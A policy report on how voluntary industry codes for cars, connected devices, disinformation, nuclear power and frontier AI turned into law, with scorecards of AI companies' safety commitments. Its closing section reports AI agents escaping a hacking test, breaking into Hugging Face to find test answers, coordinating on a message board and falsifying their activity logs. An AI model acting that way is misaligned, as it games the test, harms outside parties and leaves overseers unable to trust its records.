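The law's first stage required little of the industry as a whole. Only the cleanest 65 percent of a manufacturer's cars counted toward its target in 2012, and the share rose to 100 percent in 2015. The Commission calculated that the cleanest 65 percent of all new cars had already averaged less than 130 grams in 2009. The law had also relaxed the goal for engines and vehicle technology from 120 grams to 130, leaving tyres, biofuels and other measures to make up the difference. In exchange, it added a target of 95 grams for 2020.

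New cars reached the 130-gram average in 2013, two years before the law fully applied. That result comes from the same laboratory test the voluntary scheme had used, which increasingly understated emissions on the road. The EU began to replace the test in 2017. It had been an official EU procedure from the start, unlike the ISO cigarette test, but carmakers learned to design for it much as cigarette makers had for theirs.

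### Britain's code for connected devices

In 2016 malicious software called Mirai took control of internet-connected cameras and other devices by trying common factory logins such as "admin". Attackers then used the devices to flood internet companies with traffic, which temporarily cut people off from Netflix and Twitter. The device makers had little reason to prevent this, because the attacks harmed other people and shoppers could not tell a secure camera from an insecure one.

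The UK government's *Secure by Design*, published in March 2018, proposed a voluntary thirteen-step code. Ministers preferred to let the market solve the problem, but said that if this did not happen, "and quickly", they would look to make the guidelines compulsory. They also promised to review progress during 2018. Companies had a clearer warning than the car makers did, because they could read a draft of what the law might contain.

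The government also wrote the code itself. Lipner's *UK Releases Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* reports that the responsible ministry developed the final version with the National Cyber Security Centre, a public body, and consulted many industry associations. Britain then led work on ETSI EN 303 645, a European technical standard based on the code and published in 2020. These are strong signs of public capacity, since officials had their own experts and produced a text that other countries could use.

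Companies were slower to respond. An annual survey by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that about one in ten manufacturers told security researchers how to report a flaw in 2018. The share had risen to just over one in four by 2022, although providing this information was one of the code's top three priorities and cost little. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill*, a law firm's summary, cites concern about uptake as a reason for the law Parliament passed in December 2022. Its requirements took effect on April 29, 2024, six years after ministers asked for quick action.

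The UK government's *Regulations* describes the legal requirements as based on the code's top three principles, but the law is less demanding than the code, especially on updates.

| Priority in the 2018 code | Requirement in the 2024 law |
|---|---|
| No default passwords | No universal default passwords |
| A public policy for reporting flaws, and timely action on reports | Information on how to report a flaw |
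| Keep the software updated | Information on how long security updates will continue |

A manufacturer can therefore meet the third requirement by announcing a short update period. The law also left out the code's other ten guidelines, including those on encrypting communications and helping customers delete their data. ISMS.online's *Are you ready for the UK’s new IoT security act* reports a debate over whether Britain had missed a chance to set a higher standard.

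Manufacturers found most of the law easy to follow. *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a UK government survey of their compliance, found that the only requirement they generally found difficult was stating how long they would provide updates. They also liked the decision to phase in a few requirements at a time. The law may have been easy to follow because manufacturers had six years to prepare, or because it asked too little of them.

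This is weaker evidence of industry influence than it looks, because the government had singled out the same three priorities in 2018, before companies knew which guidelines would become law. A narrow first stage is also a reasonable way to start if others follow. The next stage may come from the EU, whose Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers, including British companies that sell there, to provide security updates. The act's main obligations are due to apply from December 2027.

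Enforcement relies on manufacturers to declare their own compliance. Each product must come with a statement of compliance, according to BSI (2024), a British standards and certification body. A public office can investigate, and Privacy World's *What is the PSTI?* (2024) gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4 percent of global turnover.

### A disinformation code inside a law

The EU did more to prepare the binding stage of its code on disinformation. Online platforms and advertisers agreed a first version in 2018. The 2022 version had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*. These included cutting off advertising money for disinformation, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers data.

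The signatories wrote the 2022 version so that it could become a recognised code under the Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and other interests, with fines of up to 6 percent of global turnover. Companies that signed therefore knew that a law was coming and how the code would fit into it. The EU later repeated part of this arrangement for general-purpose AI.

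*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) found that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter only partly met their reporting duties in their first reports. Twitter, now called X, left the code in May 2023. An EU official had already told Reuters that its departure would make little difference because the company had not been putting in much effort (Foo). X remained subject to the act, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

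The companies that stayed asked the Commission in October 2024 to recognise the code. Before it did so, they submitted new lists of the measures they would follow. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared these lists with those from 2022 and found that the platforms had dropped 31 percent of their commitments on average.

| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 |
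|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 |

The fall was largest for fact-checking, at 64 percent. Google and Microsoft withdrew from all the fact-checking measures. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, argued that the measures were out of proportion to its risks, although its own risk assessment had rated election misinformation a high risk. TikTok would keep some of its commitments only if similar platforms did the same, an unusually open example of the free-rider problem. Every platform withdrew from a plan to fund an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted data.

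The code's coming legal status gave companies a reason to promise less. Once it was recognised, independent auditors would check their commitments every year, and a company would have a month to respond to a negative finding. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" for some of its withdrawals. The prospect of being legally bound had caused similar trouble in the European container talks.

The platforms may also have had other reasons for their cuts. They announced them in January 2025, two weeks after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the company would end fact-checking in the United States, and when a new American administration was about to oppose European rules on technology. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they no longer accepted such ads. Democracy Reporting International, which had also signed the code, replied that the public still needed to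 know how well the companies enforced the ban.

Recognition took effect on July 1, 2025, with the code's text largely unchanged. Companies can still choose which commitments to accept, and can later narrow or withdraw from them. However, a platform that refuses to take part without a good explanation may find it harder to prove that it is reducing its risks as the act requires.

### What changed in 2026

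In March 2026 platforms published their first reports since the code's recognition, covering the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging compliance with the act. But EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group, argued in July that the code had no agreed definition of success, because counting labels and deleted posts measures activity, not whether disinformation reached fewer people. It also noted that the latest meeting of the EU's Digital Services Board had not mentioned the code.

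The Commission continued to recruit members, and in October it invited QuotaClimat, the first signatory specialising in climate information (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). But adding campaign groups doesn't restore what the platforms had dropped. The Commission acted more forcefully under the act itself and issued, among other measures, preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed (EU DisinfoLab, *Disinfo Update*, November 2026).

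The backstop also depends on politics. Euronews' *EU diplomatic arm under fire for bowing to US over disinformation* (2026) describes criticism of the EU's diplomatic service for giving in to American pressure over a conference. That service does not enforce the act, but platforms may judge from such episodes how firmly the EU will resist the US government.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

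On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged the reputation of every American company that ran a nuclear plant, much as Bhopal later damaged the reputation of chemical makers. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants and spreads good practice, relying mainly on peer pressure. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the institute, Rees considers it a surprising success of self-regulation.

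INPO had no single numerical target, but outside bodies backed it strongly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) emphasises the role of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke a plant's licence. In one case INPO passed damaging information about a plant owner to the NRC, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The industry's mutual insurer also sells cover only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums.

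Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, gives the regulator much less credit. He points out that no law created INPO and attributes its creation to the operators' fear of having to pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator contributes if damage at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. But Congress added this shared liability in 1975, the same year the NRC began work, and neither prompted the operators to police one another until they saw from an accident what they could lose.

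The plants' performance improved. Industry figures show that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. The NRC imposed many new requirements during the same years, so INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement. The NRC was not a perfect backstop either. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused it of leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential, so the public has to rely largely on the NRC's records.

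Part of INPO's work later gained legal force. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set requirements or guidance for training plant workers, and in 1985 the agency decided to rely on INPO's accreditation program. A federal court ruled in 1990 that this did not satisfy Congress's instruction. In 1993 the NRC issued a binding rule that gave it the power to enforce training standards, but it continued to accept INPO accreditation as a way to comply.

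### Aviation and the lesson for AI

American aviation is a similar example. In the late 1990s the Commercial Aviation Safety Team brought together regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions to study accident data and agree on improvements. It aimed to cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years and reported a fall of 83 percent by 2008. Members adopted many improvements voluntarily, but the government already certified aircraft and airlines and could make a safety measure compulsory. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes a similar group for AI, where companies mostly work on safety separately and deal with mistakes after they happen.

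Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew four lessons from each of the two industries in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They think similar initiatives can play an important role in AI because the companies have expertise and resources that regulators need. They distinguish between the industries and qualify their findings for AI. They do not expect industry to do the job alone, and address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators. The other five are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up to work together on safety.

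Trout is more doubtful about the Forum, which he thinks has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. AI companies would have to trust their competitors, agree despite different views of the danger and avoid breaking antitrust law. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, recommends compulsory insurance, preferably through a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's. Thomas sees a more basic problem in the Forum's lack of statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

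Competition is another important difference. Most American nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a less careful rival, whereas an AI company might. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that writers on domestic safety rules are quite optimistic about adapting methods from nuclear power and other industries. But INPO and the aviation team both supplemented binding law, so their success is poor evidence that an industry body would work as well before such a law exists.

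### Which design features mattered?

| | Cars | Connected devices | Disinformation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Backstop** | Threat of an unspecified law | Threat to make the code compulsory | Law passed soon after the 2022 code | Regulator with power over licences |
| **Deadline** | 2008 for the target, none for the law | Review in 2018, no date for the law | No fixed date for recognition | None |
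| **Independent measurement** | Official test and yearly public reports | Survey of reporting policies | Company reports, with audits from 2025 | INPO and NRC inspections |
| **Authorship** | Industry, in talks with the Commission | Government, after consulting industry | Signatories, under Commission guidance | Industry for INPO's standards, NRC for the law |
| **Binding stage** | Phased in from 2012 to 2015 | 2024 | Act applied in 2023, audits of the code from 2025 | Already in force, training rule added in 1993 |

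Comparing the final results of the four regimes cannot show which feature mattered most, because the regimes differ in too many ways. Changes within one regime are more useful because the industry and the problem stay the same. In the car case, the target and the test did not change in 2007, but the law became much more likely and emissions fell faster. Even after allowing for oil prices and taxes, this supports the view that a specific, imminent rule does more to change industry behavior than a general threat.

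Under the disinformation code, however, companies accepted fewer measures as the legal consequences of accepting them grew, even though the measures barely changed between 2022 and 2025. If companies can choose their own commitments, a backstop may therefore make those commitments both more enforceable and less ambitious. The car and device laws avoided this problem by setting the same obligations for everyone. There is a different reason for caution in nuclear power, where the regulator and shared liability both existed before 1979 but didn't lead the industry to create anything like INPO.

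The evidence cannot separate the effect of who wrote a code from the effect of a threat to enforce it. Britain's government did both, and none of the four regimes combined a government-written code with no threat. The effects of deadlines and measurement are also hard to separate, because the car promise was the only one with a firm target date and also had the best public data. Together, the date and the data made the industry's failure obvious two years early. A government can legislate without comparable data, as Britain did, but it will have more trouble finding out how much its law improved security.

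## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have mostly made vaguer promises than the European car makers did, and it is often impossible to tell whether a company has kept them. But of the 20 companies that promised governments they would publish a safety framework, eight had not done so nine months after the deadline. Four leading developers have also weakened their pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

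### The eight White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out. The companies said they would:

1. test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using both their own staff and outside experts (a practice called red-teaming);
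2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks;
6. publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
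7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained. Five of the 16 companies are also among the six signatories of the September 2026 accord listed in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

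The July commitments that apply to particular models cover only those more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model available at the time. A company that never overtook the leaders of mid-2023 therefore had no duty under that text to test its models or report on them. The September version instead set the threshold at each company's own best model.

The commitments also did not explain how test results would affect a decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test.

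### How much could outsiders confirm?

The most thorough check of these commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

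The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | What companies had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated media | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or image models, so most of them passed automatically |
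| Public reports | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government |
| Testing for dangers | 35% | Eight used outside testers, and two covered every risk on the list |
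| Help with society's problems | 35% | None received credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven scored zero |

The last average is 17 percent in the paper's summary but 23 percent in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a score of zero in one place and full marks in another.

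A zero means the researchers found no adequate public proof that a company kept its promise, but the company may still have kept it. For example, it may protect its model weights well but not say how, because the details could help a thief. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published something about their precautions, so companies don't have to stay completely silent. A zero for testing is harder to excuse because the commitments included a promise to publish testing procedures. However, Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, some of which were not powerful enough to be covered by the July commitments.

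High scores can also be misleading. All 16 companies received credit for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. They would probably have described what their models can do anyway, because they have a commercial reason to. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, a gap that Wang and colleagues think may reflect how well each group's existing business fitted the commitments. The same self-selection problem complicated studies of the EPA's 33/50 program, but those researchers had emissions records, and nobody has collected comparable data on AI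 safety.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as success, require regular public reports and fit each company's role. Some signatories had promised to protect model weights, for example, even though they developed few models of their own.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The next set of commitments came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), made the frameworks due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could therefore check whether a company had published its framework on time.

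Each framework had to define the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not stay below them, it would "in the extreme" neither develop nor deploy the model. This closed the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found in the White House text by tying release to test results.

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, expected the commitments to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes him and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulation would have to accompany it.

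Four more companies signed later. In March 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The number without one was still eight that November, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). xAI, Elon Musk's company, released a draft in time for the Paris summit but did not finish its framework until August 2025.

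The Seoul promise did not prompt all 12 frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the promise was made. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are better evidence that it had an effect, because they published theirs in February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. A public deadline seems to have influenced companies that cared about their reputation with governments, but it had little effect on the others.

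Companies were also slow to keep an earlier promise that had no such deadline. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024.

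### What the frameworks commit companies to

In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches a set threshold for that ability, the company must add security or safeguards before going further. METR's online edition lists such thresholds among the common elements, along with protection of model weights, limits on misuse and conditions for halting a release.

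The frameworks define the harm to be prevented more exactly than the test results that should trigger action. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Testers cannot measure that harm in an unreleased model, so someone has to decide what score on which test makes such a disaster likely enough to act on. Companies rarely commit to a number.

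Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All the scores were low. The researchers, who work at the safety group SaferAI, thought this might be natural for such a young field. More seriously, they found that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its commitments. By that measure, the frameworks fall short of the companies' agreement in Seoul, which stated that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

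### The weakened pledges to stop

In the newest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven of the companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but two of these, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China (formerly Zhipu), still had not published a framework. The table shows how the experts judged the other five signatories.

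| Company | Current framework | Reviewers' main concern about commitments or authority | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on competitors | B− |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Can adjust its requirements in response to competitors | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions | C |
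| Meta | April 2026 | Weakened its pause commitments | C− |
| xAI | August 2025 | Gives nobody clear authority to act when a model crosses a threshold | D |

When the companies explain these changes, they cite competition. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows it to relax a requirement if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument is that a careful company that stops alone will lose its lead to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. That may be true, but if every company reserves this right, one careless developer can free the others from their promises. TikTok attached a similar condition to some of its commitments on disinformation.

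Whether the changes broke the Seoul agreement is debatable. Its text lets companies alter their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons, so a company could weaken its pledge and still comply with the text. But a company's promise not to build a model it cannot make safe loses most of its value if the company may build the model whenever a competitor does. The forestalling model leaves out easily reversed promises like these frameworks.

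In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause, but none offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals would take effect only if several leading companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped together on terms each could verify.

Companies have sometimes restricted their models voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, limited access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for some of them. The frameworks are meant to produce this kind of caution, but fear of lawsuits or public backlash could have led to the same decision.

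Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades reflect those views, but anyone can check the changes in wording by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral failed to publish the framework it promised.

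The trend in overall grades is less informative because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use since the previous edition, which Cumming announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower grade and one a higher grade. Several companies had dropped earlier bans on military work, but neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments covered such work.

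### What became standard practice and what remains hidden

The leading developers have come to share several practices since 2023. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all publish frameworks, report on tests for dangerous abilities, use outside testers and pay people who find certain weaknesses. Of the eight companies in the Wang study that made audio or image models, six helped lead a group that sets technical standards for labelling such content. These are real gains in norms and methods, although companies made some of the recent improvements because laws requiring frameworks were coming.

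Outside testing is less independent than it sounds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers, which creates a conflict of interest similar to that of privacy certifiers such as TRUSTe. Other companies disclose little about whether testers can publish what they find. OpenAI also told the institute that it completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use, so outsiders could not warn of dangers during that period. None of the companies in the index had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helped people carry out dangerous tasks.

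The promise to share information is even harder to check. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incidents they had reported. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a vulnerability could help attackers. A public body could receive the details in confidence, but OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

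Outsiders also rely on the companies to say whether they are following their frameworks. In the institute's survey, Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of theirs into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still doing so two years after Seoul. None of these answers came from an independent audit. It is also unclear who at some companies could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and the reviewers could not identify anyone at Google DeepMind who could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

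### Are the commitments failing on accountability?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, by Tony Rost, gives the laboratories' commitments its lowest rating, "failing", on accountability. Rost's test requires that outsiders can observe what a company does, and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. A company could keep every promise and still fail, because the test assesses whether it could be held to account for breaking one.

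Rost concludes that the commitments meet none of these conditions. Some observers thought Anthropic weakened its framework when it revised it in May 2025, but no outside body could object or demand a justification. No review followed when OpenAI dissolved a team working on the control of highly capable AI in 2024.

Rost's rating is too harsh on the first condition. Wang and colleagues could confirm about half of what they looked for, and critics noticed the weakened pledges because the companies had published them. Rost is more persuasive on the other two conditions. Four of the nine companies did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and they faced no penalty. The White House and Seoul commitments have no equivalent to the financial penalties provided for in the tobacco industry's 1964 code, or to the chemical industry association's power to expel a member.

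Rost was the only person to rate the commitments, and compared them with just five other arrangements, such as the regulation of AI in medical devices. The comparison cannot show whether oversight is weak because the models are so capable or because the companies designed it that way. Rost offers the broader patterns as hypotheses. These limits matter less for the finding on accountability, since other researchers can confirm that no body has power over the commitments.

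Consumer law may be a weak substitute in the United States. The FTC could in principle treat a broken safety policy as deception, as it has done with broken privacy promises. But the agency would have to show that the company had said something untrue, which is difficult if the company promised only to consider a pause.

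## What from the AI commitments became law or public testing capacity?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large AI developers publish safety frameworks, much as companies had promised in Seoul. The EU has its own version, under which developers send more of the detail to a regulator. But neither California nor New York gave officials a right to test the models. Government testers in Britain and the United States still need a company's permission to examine a model before its release.

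### How a company policy became a legal duty

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 as its own policy. In the Seoul commitments, 20 companies promised to do the same, and California made it a legal duty in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) cites the voluntary frameworks as part of the case for the law. The findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, but that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public. New York legislators put nearly the same finding in the final version of their RAISE Act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, a press release from the office of SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, describes the California bill as codifying the companies' commitments.

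After the voluntary phase, legislators still thought a law was necessary. They took the best companies' practice as proof that the duty was reasonable, and imposed it because other companies' practice had gaps. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The RAISE Act takes effect a year later.

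| | Seoul commitments (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | 20 companies that chose to sign | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| **What they must publish** | A framework | A framework, any major change to it with reasons, and a report on each new model | The same, but the framework must describe practices "in detail" |
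| **Serious incidents** | No duty to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Who checks** | Nobody with legal power | The emergency services office receives reports, and the Attorney General can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules, and the Attorney General can sue |
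| **Maximum penalty** | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The most important change in SB 53 is that a large developer must now follow the safety framework it publishes, and may not mislead anyone about whether it does. California can therefore act against a developer that violates its own framework without first showing that it deceived consumers. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities.

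The Seoul promise to halt a model that is too dangerous did not become law. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it sets thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them and how it reviews the results before release. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This gives companies a reason to promise less, as the platforms did when the EU's disinformation code was about to gain legal status. Anthropic dropped its firm pause pledge in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta weakened theirs in April, all within four months of SB 53 taking effect. The timing is consistent with that motive, but the companies attributed such changes to competition, and nobody has shown that the law influenced them.

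Brookings, a research institution, describes much of SB 53 as codifying what major companies already claim to do, which leaves a "level playing field" as its main benefit. Even that benefit is uncertain, because Mistral and Z.ai, two Seoul signatories that had not published frameworks by June 2026, probably earned too little in 2025 to fall under the law's duty to publish them. Outsiders also find it hard to tell which models cross the computing threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above it. The number is probably low because companies disclose so little about training.

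### What lawmakers took out

Before SB 53, Wiener tried to pass SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", and he vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended that the state trust companies to design their own safety practices but verify their claims.

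In the summer of 2025, an analysis by the California State Assembly described a version of SB 53 that restored audits. They would have checked each year whether developers followed their own protocols, with a delayed start to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Instead of audits, the final text requires only that a company disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

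New York's law lost more of its original provisions. The legislature's June 2025 bill would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the law also lost the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

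New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and reports as identical, although New York's demand for detail could matter if a company publishes something vague. CSIS concludes that the stricter state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

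By the standard set out earlier, this is good evidence of dilution, because the abandoned drafts show what legislators would otherwise have required. It is weaker evidence of capture, because although companies lobbied for the changes, people outside the industry also disagreed about what the public needed. In his veto message, for instance, Newsom argued that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security by ignoring smaller models that might prove just as dangerous. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

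Industry did not win everywhere. Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluation in its 2026 law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York created an office with the power to write further rules. Large developers will fund the office, and they may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share. New York's law does more for public capacity than California's, which gave new duties to existing offices.

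### The first year of SB 53

The first accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The group argued that the company's framework required safeguards at that rating against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

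OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model was both strong at hacking and able to work alone for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Under SB 53, companies can use such vagueness as a legal defence, because the state would have to prove that a company broke a rule the company wrote itself.

A more serious case followed that summer, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A group of them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that others had set up, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

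At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's emergency services office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of the law's definition requires that someone has already been harmed. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A company has to report a catastrophic risk only once harm results, and the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

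One clause, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless the company was running a test designed to provoke that behavior. OpenAI's test was about hacking, and the agents had falsified logs, so the clause could arguably have applied. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law does not specify how to measure that increase.

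Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead. A duty to report would have informed officials of the attack but might not have prevented it.

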